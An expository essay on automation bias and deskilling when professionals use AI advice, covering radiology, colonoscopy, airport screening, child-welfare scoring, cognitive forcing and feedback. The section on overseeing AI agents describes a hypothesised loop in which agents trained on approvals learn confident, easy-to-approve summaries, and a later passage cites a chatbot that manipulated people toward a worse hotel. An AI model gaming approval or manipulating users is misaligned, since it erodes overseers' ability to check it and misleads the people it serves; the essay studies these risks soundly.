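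People can give advice too little weight for different reasons. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes fact-checkers who mainly overrated their own information. In an experiment with more than 225 radiologists, the main problem was that they treated the AI as less accurate than it was. To help tell these reasons apart, a tester could ask people how confident they are in their own judgement and how accurate they think the model is.

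### What trust, workload, time and search records add

Trust questionnaires are easy to administer and predict some behaviour. In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, someone whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following the chatbot's wrong answers. However, participants filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot may have affected their ratings.

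People may accept a piece of advice even when they have little trust in it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed short descriptions of invented patients to 59 people who said they were nurses and nine who said they were doctors. Each participant accepted or rejected 21 recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong. After each decision, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the recommendation, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it, and then learned whether it was right.

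The average of the three ratings was about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones, yet participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%). They also rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%), including 26 cases in which no decision was recorded within the 45-second limit. Excluding missing decisions, they rejected 13% of right recommendations and accepted 52% of wrong ones.

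This is less contradictory than it sounds, because the statistical model implies that a typical nurse in the study would give right advice an average rating of about 4.8 and wrong advice about 4.0, the middle of the scale. With a rating at the midpoint, accepting half of the wrong advice is roughly what one might expect. Choudhury and colleagues did not test whether individuals accepted the same recommendations they distrusted, and they acknowledge that the averages cannot show that anyone recognised an error before accepting it. The ratings were also not independent of the decisions, because people had just accepted or rejected the advice on the same screen. The study still gives hospitals good reason not to treat a fall in reported trust as proof that staff are catching errors.

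Workload scales measure how demanding the work felt. The best known, the NASA Task Load Index, covers mental demand, time pressure, effort and three other aspects. A lower score with the software could mean that the software has taken over tedious measuring, or that radiologists have stopped checking its output. A higher score can be a warning even when accuracy hasn't dropped, because radiologists may not be able to sustain the extra effort through a normal shift.

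Decision time is ambiguous in the same way. A radiologist who takes 15 seconds instead of 40 may be saving time on easy scans or copying the software. Comparing times within a session is more informative. If radiologists slow down when the software contradicts their first judgement, they are probably weighing the disagreement. If they spend no longer on difficult scans than on easy ones once the software has marked both as clear, they may have stopped examining the scans. Time limits can distort these figures, so testers should separately report decisions that ran out of time.

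Records of what information people looked up come closest to measuring automation bias itself. Suppose two radiologists miss the same tumour after the software marks the scan as clear. One compares the scan with last year's and judges the shadow harmless. The other signs the report without opening last year's scan. Their accuracy is identical, but only the second failed to check; the first may need help reading such shadows. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere, so they cannot say how those who overruled the AI did so.

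A useful log records which files a person opened, for how long, and whether before or after seeing the advice. It cannot show what they took in. The plant operators Bainbridge described, for example, could write down numbers without noticing them. Radiologists who know the hospital counts opened files may open more of them without reading more closely. A few test cases in which only the patient's earlier scan reveals the tumour would show whether radiologists had compared it with the current one.

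## Checking human judgement after the system is in use

Radiologists who pass a test in March may fail the same test in December. By then they have grown used to the software, the developer has probably updated it, the hospital may have bought a new scanner, and nobody has read a full day's scans unaided since the spring.

An update that makes the model more accurate can still make the decisions worse. Suppose the old version is wrong on ten scans in every hundred. The radiologists have learned where it tends to fail and correct six of those errors, so four remain. The new version is wrong on only six scans in every hundred, but its errors are of a different kind and the radiologists correct just one, so five remain.

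Staff may not notice when a system performs badly. Sánchez describes a sepsis prediction model that hospitals were already using when an outside evaluation found that its ROC area was only 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Routine use had not revealed the problem. Similarly, most doctors in the heart-sound experiment never remarked that their model was failing.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

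The best-known evidence that skills fade comes from four Polish clinics that installed software to mark polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. The clinics were taking part in a trial, so the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided procedures from the three months before installation with unaided procedures from the three months after. It left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after installation, while staff were getting used to the software. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

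| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the endoscopist found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with the AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with the AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), about a fifth of the earlier rate. It fell at all four clinics, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure, which matter most for preventing cancer, did not change, but these were rare enough that the study could have missed a real decline.

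This was an observational study with no comparison clinics working without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. For example, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 procedures in the second period, against 795 in the first. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, and the records omit the reason for the procedure in more than a third of cases. The endoscopists may also have hurried, but the researchers could not check this because they had no data on how long the endoscopists spent examining the bowel.

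Budzyń and colleagues also mention regression to the mean, because detection rates fell most at the two clinics where they started highest. Regression to the mean could explain the differences between clinics, but it explains the overall fall only if the overall detection rate was unusually high in the first period.

The bottom row of the table is another reason for caution. Randomised trials suggest that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points, so with the same patients and skill, the rate with AI should have been around 36%, but it was 25.3%. Either the software helped much less than in the trials, or something lowered detection throughout the second period. Lost skill could have lowered it, but so could different patients or a heavier workload.

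The Polish researchers called their work hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about the paper, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) under the same title. That seems right. The study is a good reason to measure unaided performance, but a poor basis for predicting how far it will fall at a given hospital.

The measured effect of AI also depends on the baseline. Detection with AI was about three points higher than in unaided procedures from the same period, but three points lower than in the same clinics before they began using AI.

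### Lasting loss or passing habit

A radiologist who performs worse after a year of using a model may have lost skill at reading scans, or may still have the skill but search less carefully when the model is available. Testing each explanation requires a different comparison. The invented figures below show radiologists' accuracy on scans that the model gets wrong.

| When the hospital tests them | Judgement suffers only when advice is on screen | A habit that fades | Lasting loss of skill |
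|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before the model arrives | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| With the advice on screen | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Unaided, on a day off from the model | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Unaided, two months after the model is removed | 60% | 60% | 50% |

A hospital that tests people only with the advice on screen cannot tell whether any harm to their judgement is limited to work with the model, carries over briefly to work without it, or lasts. One day without the model shows whether the harm carries over, but only a longer period shows whether it lasts. People who recover during that period may have relearned the skill through practice, so the hospital should record the first unaided day separately. It also needs to test colleagues who never had the model. If their accuracy falls by four points over the same months and the users' accuracy falls by six, the model accounts for only two points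 of the users' decline.

The Polish study compared work before AI with unaided work while AI was still in regular use, so it could not distinguish a habit from a lasting loss of skill. A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), included a period after AI was removed. In it, 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The trial measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

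| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary, disappearing once people stop using the software.

That is possible, but the trial cannot rule out a smaller lasting loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, which would exceed the three-point limit the hospital set earlier for unaided reading. The less experienced endoscopists had about 17 more months of practice by the third phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in that phase. A loss that people make up within their first dozen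 unaided procedures would also barely show in an average over a hundred.

Timing also fails to explain a third result. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, discusses a Japanese study that followed endoscopists for three years and found no decline in procedures done without AI, although AI remained in use alongside them. Those who were already good at finding adenomas even improved. The study covered one centre, the software's developers took part, and three years is long enough for people to improve for other reasons. (The editorial wrongly describes the Polish decline as concentrated among less experienced endoscopists. That study had none.)

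Learning with AI might even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues report that trainees taught with AI later did better on their own than trainees taught without it, but the comparison involved only six people. The colonoscopy studies don't settle whether AI causes a lasting loss of skill, so a hospital has to check its own staff.

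### Unaided sessions, second readings and override logs

The most direct check is to switch the model off at scheduled times. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of practice without AI, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Unaided sessions also give people practice, which a log or questionnaire cannot do. Many staff may welcome these sessions. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

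The hospital should choose the unaided days at random, because a department that switches the software off only on quiet days will get misleadingly good results. If the software helps, patients seen on unaided days lose some of its benefit. For scans, the hospital can avoid this by running the software after the radiologist has recorded an unaided reading, and showing its marks before the report goes out. However, the radiologist then makes the first reading knowing that advice will follow, so some sessions with old scans and no advice are still worthwhile.

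Such sessions produce results slowly. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22%, a clinic needs about 810 procedures before and 810 after, even if it ignores differences between endoscopists. Over a few months, it can therefore monitor the department as a whole but not each endoscopist.

In a blind second review, another radiologist rereads a sample of scans without seeing the software's marks or the first decision. The sample must include scans that everyone regarded as healthy, because these could contain missed tumours. A simple random sample contains few errors, so the hospital may review more of the scans on which the radiologist and the software disagreed, but it then has to weight the results to correct for overrepresenting those scans.

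| | Scans in a month | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist and software disagreed | 500 | 200 | 20 | 50 |
| Radiologist and software agreed | 9,500 | 200 | 2 | 95 |

The reviewers found ten times as many errors among the disagreements, but there were probably more errors in total among the agreements. The estimate of 95 is very rough because it is based on only two errors, which are compatible with a total anywhere from about 12 to 340. But a hospital that reviewed only disagreements would never see the cases in which a radiologist made a mistake by following the software.

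Override logs are easy to collect, since the software can record them automatically, but they are hard to interpret. If radiologists overruled the software on 8% of scans last year and 4% this year, they may have become complacent, or the software may have improved. If the second review shows that the software's error rate also fell by half, there is little reason to worry. If the error rate stayed the same, the radiologists are probably letting more errors through.

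### Planted threats at the airport

For more than twenty years, airports have mixed known cases into screeners' ordinary work with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they see anything suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, they inspect the bag again without the added image. In the version described by Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, screeners also get a message when they miss a planted threat.

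The largest test of the method is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system placed a threat in 2.9% of bags. The data also included the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

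Screeners who caught more planted threats also caught more real ones. Those whose detection rate for planted threats was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. This is good evidence that seeding measures the ability to detect real threats. However, screeners caught a larger share of the planted threats than of the real ones, so a score of 90% does not mean that they would find 90% of real weapons. The method can rank screeners or show a change over time, but its scores overstate how safe the airport is.

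Judging one person also takes many planted threats. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7, enough to compare groups, took 93 to 189 threats per person, depending on the half-year. A reliability of 0.9, which they consider ideal when a score affects someone's job, took 357 to 728. The average screener saw 345 in six months, and few hospitals could show a radiologist that many seeded errors.

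The machines in this study had no automatic detector for explosives, so the screeners searched the images themselves rather than checking a model's advice. Threat image projection shows that planting cases in live work is practical and informative, but not how well the method detects automation bias. To detect that bias, a hospital would have to plant wrong advice.

### What 60 seeded errors can show

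Suppose the hospital plants 60 errors over three months and its radiologists catch 48, or 80%. A suitable 95% confidence interval for a share p out of n cases is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.8, n = 60 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 88%. The hospital can be fairly sure that its radiologists catch more than half of such errors, but not that they catch at least three-quarters.

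If they catch 42 of 60 seeded errors in the next three months, the rate has dropped from 80% to 70%. The interval for this ten-point difference runs from a fall of about 25 points to a rise of 5, so the drop could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 80% to 70%, the test needs about 290 seeded errors in each period.

Estimates for individuals are much less precise than the estimate for the group. If 20 radiologists see three errors each and one of them catches two, the interval for that person's catch rate runs from 21% to 94%. Clustering has little effect on the group estimate here, because with a within-person correlation of 0.1, the 60 decisions are equivalent to 50 independent ones.

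Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If the hospital tests for a decline every month and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year in which nothing changes. The hospital should either decide before it starts how many checks to run and how large a decline will trigger action, or use a stricter threshold for each check.

### Consent, harm and familiarity

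A false threat in a suitcase harms nobody, because the screener looks at the real bag again, but wrong advice about a real patient can harm that patient. If radiologists catch 80% of seeded errors, they will follow the other 20%, and a patient will get the wrong treatment unless something stops the report. It is much safer to insert an old scan with a known outcome under an invented patient's name, together with a mistake the software actually made on that scan. The hospital must keep these cases out of real medical records and make sure they never delay an urgent scan. If a test needs a live case, the system must reveal the error before the decision takes effect.

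Staff should know that the hospital plants errors, but not when. The airport screeners knew that the system monitored them, and the Norwegian endoscopists consented to the use of their data. Secret checks might measure ordinary behaviour slightly better, but staff who discover them may distrust the hospital and the software, which would change how they use its advice.

The advance agreement should also cover who sees the results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers can later use the data to judge performance. It also cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. For example, radiologists whose bonus depends on overruling seeded errors may start overruling good advice as well. Reporting only group results reduces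 both risks, and with a few dozen errors, individual results would mean little anyway.

People also learn to recognise planted cases. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which airport screeners judged about a third of planted images unrealistic. At the airport in their own study, screeners caught a rising share of planted threats over the four years, although staff replaced at least 10% of the images every year. The screeners may have become more skilled or may have remembered the images, and the data could not show which. A hospital can check for this by comparing how often radiologists catch old and new planted errors of similar difficulty. If they catch 90% of errors that have been in use for a year and 75% of new ones, familiarity explains much of their apparent skill.

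### When the outcome is known only for some decisions

Using the hospital's own records instead of these tests would provide thousands of real decisions, but the decision often determines whether anyone learns the right answer. This is the same selective labels problem that arose with bail.

Suppose the software flags 200 scans. The radiologists order biopsies for 120 of them, find 60 cancers, and dismiss the other 80. If the dismissed scans contain two cancers, the radiologists have sorted the flags very well. If they contain 40, the radiologists have done no better than chance, since half of the scans in each group showed cancer. The hospital's records look the same in both cases until the missed patients fall ill, and some of those patients may go to another hospital.

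The hospital can address this by following up a random sample of the dismissed cases, for example with a second reading and a later scan. If it samples 40 of the 80 and finds no cancer, it can be fairly confident that the cancer rate among the dismissed cases is below about 7%.

The same gap affects one of the most encouraging studies of people correcting a model. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline workers a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for risk. The workers decided which calls to investigate. The county later found that a fault had given the tool wrong information, often a zero where a family had a history with public services, so some of the displayed scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) treated this as a natural experiment, an accident that changes one thing much as a researcher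 might on purpose. They worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions up to the end of 2017.

The workers paid attention to the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the calls it would have placed in the highest-risk group, and afterwards they investigated 71% of such calls. But they often went against scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. They investigated calls that belonged in the highest-risk group about equally often, however low the displayed score was.

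Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The tool labelled some calls "mandatory" to investigate, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close them. They investigated 66% of all calls with this label and 57% of those given it by mistake. The 57% is rightly lower, but it is about the same as the rate for truly high-risk calls before the tool existed, so the label may have led to some needless investigations.

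De-Arteaga and colleagues also report that the share of investigated calls that led to a new or existing welfare case rose from 37% to 44%. The increase suggests better choices, but the figures cover only the calls that workers investigated, about 45% of the total, so they leave out any child whose call was wrongly dismissed. The main comparison is also limited, because the corrected score is only the tool's estimate of risk, and a worker who departs from it may be right.

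The workers could see the family records, so they had the correct information even when the tool did not. They had also learned to judge calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who had never worked without a score, would do as well. We cannot tell from their study, but a hospital can find out if it keeps every score or mark its software displayed, along with the version that produced it. It can then use the next fault as a ready-made test, comparing staff who trained before the software arrived with those who trained after.

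### Does overseeing AI agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make the broadest claim about loss of skill, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their paper is about AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and testing a program in many steps, with little human direction. Someone has to approve the risky steps, but the agent produces plans and actions faster than a person can read them, so the person gets tired of requests and approves them without much thought. Like the plant operators Bainbridge described, they also lose skills they no longer practise.

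Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train the agent on them, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would weaken oversight further. They infer this risk from how developers train models and do not show that it has happened.

In the field evidence, watching for errors does not always seem to make people worse at catching them. The colonoscopy studies disagree about whether skill declines. The hotline workers, who had independent information and earlier training, were still correcting wrong scores during the 17 months after their tool arrived. The airport screeners, whose whole job is to watch for rare threats, caught more planted ones over four years, even if familiarity explains part of the rise. They had frequent feedback and changed position about every 20 minutes.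 The risk of decline is greatest where people lose practice, feedback and independent information, and they can lose all three when overseeing an agent.

None of these people were overseeing agents, so the paper could still be right about agents. Its direct evidence is mostly users' own accounts of boredom and inattention, along with studies of other kinds of AI. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers also set limits before the agent starts, plan the task with it, and review the result. A check that counts only approvals would miss most of that work.

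Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They note that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent acts, and they argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The second point is a good reason to repeat tests often, but neither point shows that people's judgement is getting worse.

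One of their own proposals, planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the person catches them, would help test the claim. A company could do this with its developers in their first month with an agent and again after six months, using fresh errors of equal difficulty. It could give the same errors to colleagues who still write their code by hand. If only the agent's users got worse, and they stayed worse after some weeks without it, that would provide the evidence now missing for the claim.

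## Deciding what to change when human input has degraded

When radiologists' results fall outside a hospital's limits, the cause may be a software update or a new scanner rather than the radiologists. If the software and scans have changed little, what to change depends on which measure got worse.

| What the test found | A change worth trying | What it could spoil |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold moved, but d' did not | Agree on the threshold again, adjust how readily the software flags scans, and tell radiologists their hit and false-alarm rates | The threshold may move too far the other way |
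| Radiologists follow the software on the wrong scans | Provide evidence they can check quickly, and feedback on individual scans | Reading may take longer |
| Radiologists follow the software too often | Warn them about its errors, or have them answer first | They may reject right advice |
| Radiologists follow the software too rarely | Show them its record on scans like theirs | They may accept more wrong advice |
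| Radiologists read worse when the software is off | Schedule unaided sessions | Some patients lose the software's benefit |

The wrong remedy can lower accuracy while appearing to work. Suppose that in 100 disagreements the software is right 70 times and the radiologists 30 times, and that the radiologists adopt the software's answer 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong. They end up with 62 correct answers, and their main problem is that they cannot tell good advice from bad. If a general warning cuts adoption to 60% across the board, they adopt fewer wrong answers (18 instead of 24), but their correct answers fall to 54. If a course on where the software tends to fail cuts adoption to 40% when the software is wrong and leaves it at 80% when the software is right, their correct answers rise to 74.

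| | Harmful switches | Right final decisions in 100 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 24 | 62 |
| After the warning | 18 | 54 |
| After the course | 12 | 74 |

A hospital that counted only harmful switches would think the warning had succeeded.

Comparing results before and after a change is also unreliable. Hospitals usually act after a bad result, so regression to the mean can make even a useless change seem to have worked. It is safer to introduce the change for randomly chosen radiologists first, test everyone on scans they haven't seen, and test again some months later to check whether the effect has faded.

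### Recording one's own answer first

The best-known evidence for cognitive forcing comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Its 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it.

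| Share of meals for which people picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing cut the share of wrong suggestions people followed from 64% to 48%, and its three versions did not differ detectably. Cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy people had lost on meals the AI got wrong.

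But cognitive forcing did not improve accuracy across all meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with cognitive forcing. This five-point loss is uncertain because each overall average has a margin of error of about four points. If the loss is real, cognitive forcing raises accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, cognitive forcing would lower accuracy by almost four points.

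Buçinca and colleagues also found that cognitive forcing helped people with a high need for cognition (those who enjoy effortful thinking) more than others on one measure. After wrong advice, their success rate at choosing both the ingredient to replace and its best replacement rose from 2% to 11%, while everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%. But the two groups improved about equally at spotting the ingredient to replace, so the evidence for an unequal benefit is mixed.

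Later experiments have been less encouraging. In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, answering first did not appear to protect the doctors. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested 150 people in conversations with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example into choosing a more expensive hotel with worse ratings. Without a warning, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning that appeared at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly lower than without a warning.

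The two groups that got the warning did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that writing a response weakened the warning. But it gives no reason to add that step. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 experiment by Shrika Vejandla and others in which cognitive forcing failed to protect people from biased advice about mental health emergencies. A hospital should therefore treat answering first as one option to test, and include plenty of scans on which the software is right.

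### Warnings about error

How a hospital words its software's error rate may affect how people use the software. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had 175 university students play doctors and classify tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. The students judged 60 samples with a biased AI, then 25 without it. The researchers told one group beforehand that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told another that it was right 80% of the time, and told a third nothing about its accuracy.

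The first two groups had the same information, but emphasising errors did more to stop students from following wrong advice. It also made them less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later worked alone. In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced this carry-over. In a third, with 243 people, those who had the AI and a warning still made more errors than those who worked without the AI.

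The samples were easy to classify unaided, so students who ignored the AI and counted cells lost nothing, but radiologists who ignored a good model would lose its help on scans they find hard. Vicente and Matute cite earlier work by Kim and Song in which people accepted an AI's recommendations less often after learning its accuracy, whether it was stated as "80% accuracy" or a "20% error rate". A hospital could tell half of its radiologists that the software "misses one tumour in 20" and the other half that it "finds 95% of tumours", then count how often each group rejects the software's correct marks and its incorrect ones.

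### Explanations, and evidence without a recommendation

Explanations seem to help most when they make advice easy to check. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. People were less likely to follow wrong suggestions when given a partial explanation than when given none, and a full explanation worked better still. In both tasks, people could quickly check the suggestions themselves. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2023 paper by Helena Vasconcelos and others, whose five experiments suggest that explanations reduce overreliance when they reduce the effort of checking.

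An explanation that is hard to check may make the advice more convincing without helping people judge whether it is right. *Who Does What?* cites research in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers. Software that advises a radiologist could show last year's image of the same spot, which the radiologist can compare in seconds. A coloured map of the pixels that influenced the advice would be much harder to judge.

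A more radical change is to show people the evidence without a recommendation. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. Benk and Miller's participants likewise showed no detectable shift in threshold when they explored the evidence without a recommendation.

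People who ignored the flags would have produced the same result, so a hospital also has to check that showing radiologists only the evidence still helps them when the software is right. If they find fewer tumours with unlabelled measurements than with circles, the hospital may have removed the bias by taking away the help the software gave.

The best display may vary from case to case. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) trained a program on the decisions of 142 people who had prescribed exercise with different kinds of AI help. The program learned to choose between kinds of help, such as a recommendation with an explanation or an explanation alone, based on the AI's certainty and the person's knowledge and need for cognition. In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the version designed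 to maximise accuracy led to better decisions than any fixed kind of help and achieved complementarity.

Preserving skill was harder. A version designed to help people learn preserved skill better than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition. A hospital whose radiologists have lost skill therefore has more reason to schedule unaided practice than to rely on a better display. It can test the practice by randomly assigning some radiologists to work without the software one day a week, then comparing how well all of them read new scans unaided after three months.

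### Feedback and incentives

People can hardly learn when to trust a model if nobody tells them when it was wrong. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 370 results collected by Vaccaro and colleagues, recording whether participants were told the right answer after each case. This is the latest version of the reanalysis, which first appeared in 2025. The scores below compare people and AI together with the better of the two alone.

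| Experimental conditions | Number of results | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Among experiments with explanations, those that also gave feedback scored 0.60 higher (95% interval 0 to 0.94). In experiments without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. A plausible reason is that feedback teaches people which explanations accompany wrong answers.

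The word "crucial" in the title is too strong for this evidence. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none of them randomly varied whether participants got it, so those ten may have differed from the rest in other ways. But the typical experiment gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice or feedback, which Berger and colleagues reasonably consider a poor chance to learn. The results may therefore underestimate what experienced users could achieve.

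Feedback at work is also slower than in a laboratory, and it may never come for scans that everyone cleared. Training on old scans with known outcomes avoids both problems, because the radiologist can see the right answer immediately after each decision.

Financial incentives had only small or inconsistent effects in the emissions and film-question experiments. If a hospital tries them, it should reward correct final decisions, whether the advice was good or bad.

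### Dividing the work differently

If no change to the display or training is enough, the hospital can change who decides what. The invented example below covers 800 routine scans and 200 unusual ones. The software is right on 96% of the routine scans and 60% of the unusual ones. The radiologist is right on 90% of the routine scans and 80% of the unusual ones.

| Arrangement | Routine scans right | Unusual scans right | Total right of 1,000 | Scans the radiologist reads |
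|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 720 | 160 | 880 | 1,000 |
| Software alone | 768 | 120 | 888 | 0 |
| Radiologist decides after seeing the advice | 758 | 146 | 904 | 1,000 |
| Software takes routine scans, radiologist takes unusual ones | 768 | 160 | 928 | 200 |
| A formula combines their separate judgements (best case) | 788 | 162 | 950 | 1,000 |

The third row assumes that radiologists keep 97% of the software's right answers on routine scans and 95% on unusual ones, and correct 40% of its errors on both. Splitting the scans does better and saves four-fifths of the reading, but it depends on recognising an unusual scan before anyone has read it. If 40 unusual scans went to the software by mistake, and it was right on only 10% of them because they were the most unusual, the total would fall from 928 to 900, slightly below ordinary advice. A trial of this arrangement therefore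 has to test the sorting as well as the reading.

Radiologists would also see a different mix of scans, with more or fewer tumours, which could shift their thresholds. And they would get no practice on routine scans, though they would need that practice if the software broke down.

In the last arrangement, the radiologist and the software judge each scan separately and a formula produces the answer. Berger and colleagues note that combining independent judgements statistically has a well-documented record of beating both people and AI alone. If both give well-calibrated probabilities based on unrelated evidence, the rule is:

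combined odds = radiologist's odds × software's odds / odds before anyone looks at the scan

Suppose one scan in ten contains a tumour, and for a particular scan the radiologist puts the chance at 30% and the software puts it at 40%. The combined odds are (3/7 × 2/3) / (1/9) = 2.57, or a 72% chance. This is higher than either estimate because each found evidence that raised the chance well above 10%. If both were reacting to the same shadow, the formula would count it twice, so the hospital has to estimate the overlap from past scans. The figure of 950 in the table assumes no overlap, so it is an upper limit.

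This method keeps radiologists' judgements independent and gives them practice on every scan. But it saves no reading time, and the formula cannot use facts left out of both judgements.

Some medical systems already use a less sweeping division of work between doctors and AI. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025 to tell adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Doctors set the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or tell a patient to seek help.

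### The case for removing the doctor

The most drastic change is to let the model decide alone. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three colleagues argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, in five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. They predict that AI will be ready to do these tasks alone in some workflows by 2030. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they make an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there.

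They first claim that AI already equals or outperforms doctors at these tasks. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists some of their evidence. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine specialists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302 cases. In a trial of insulin dosing, patients who used a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

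Their second claim is that doctors who check an AI that outperforms them make its decisions worse. They rely on Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people and AI together did worse than AI alone when the AI was the better of the two. They add that doctors tend to distrust algorithms and may lose skill by using them. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Southwick (2026) quotes Emanuel on an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. Such an AI would make ten errors in 10,000 cases. Doctors who overruled 0.2% of its right answers would introduce about 20 errors, so they would do net harm even if they caught all ten of the AI's.

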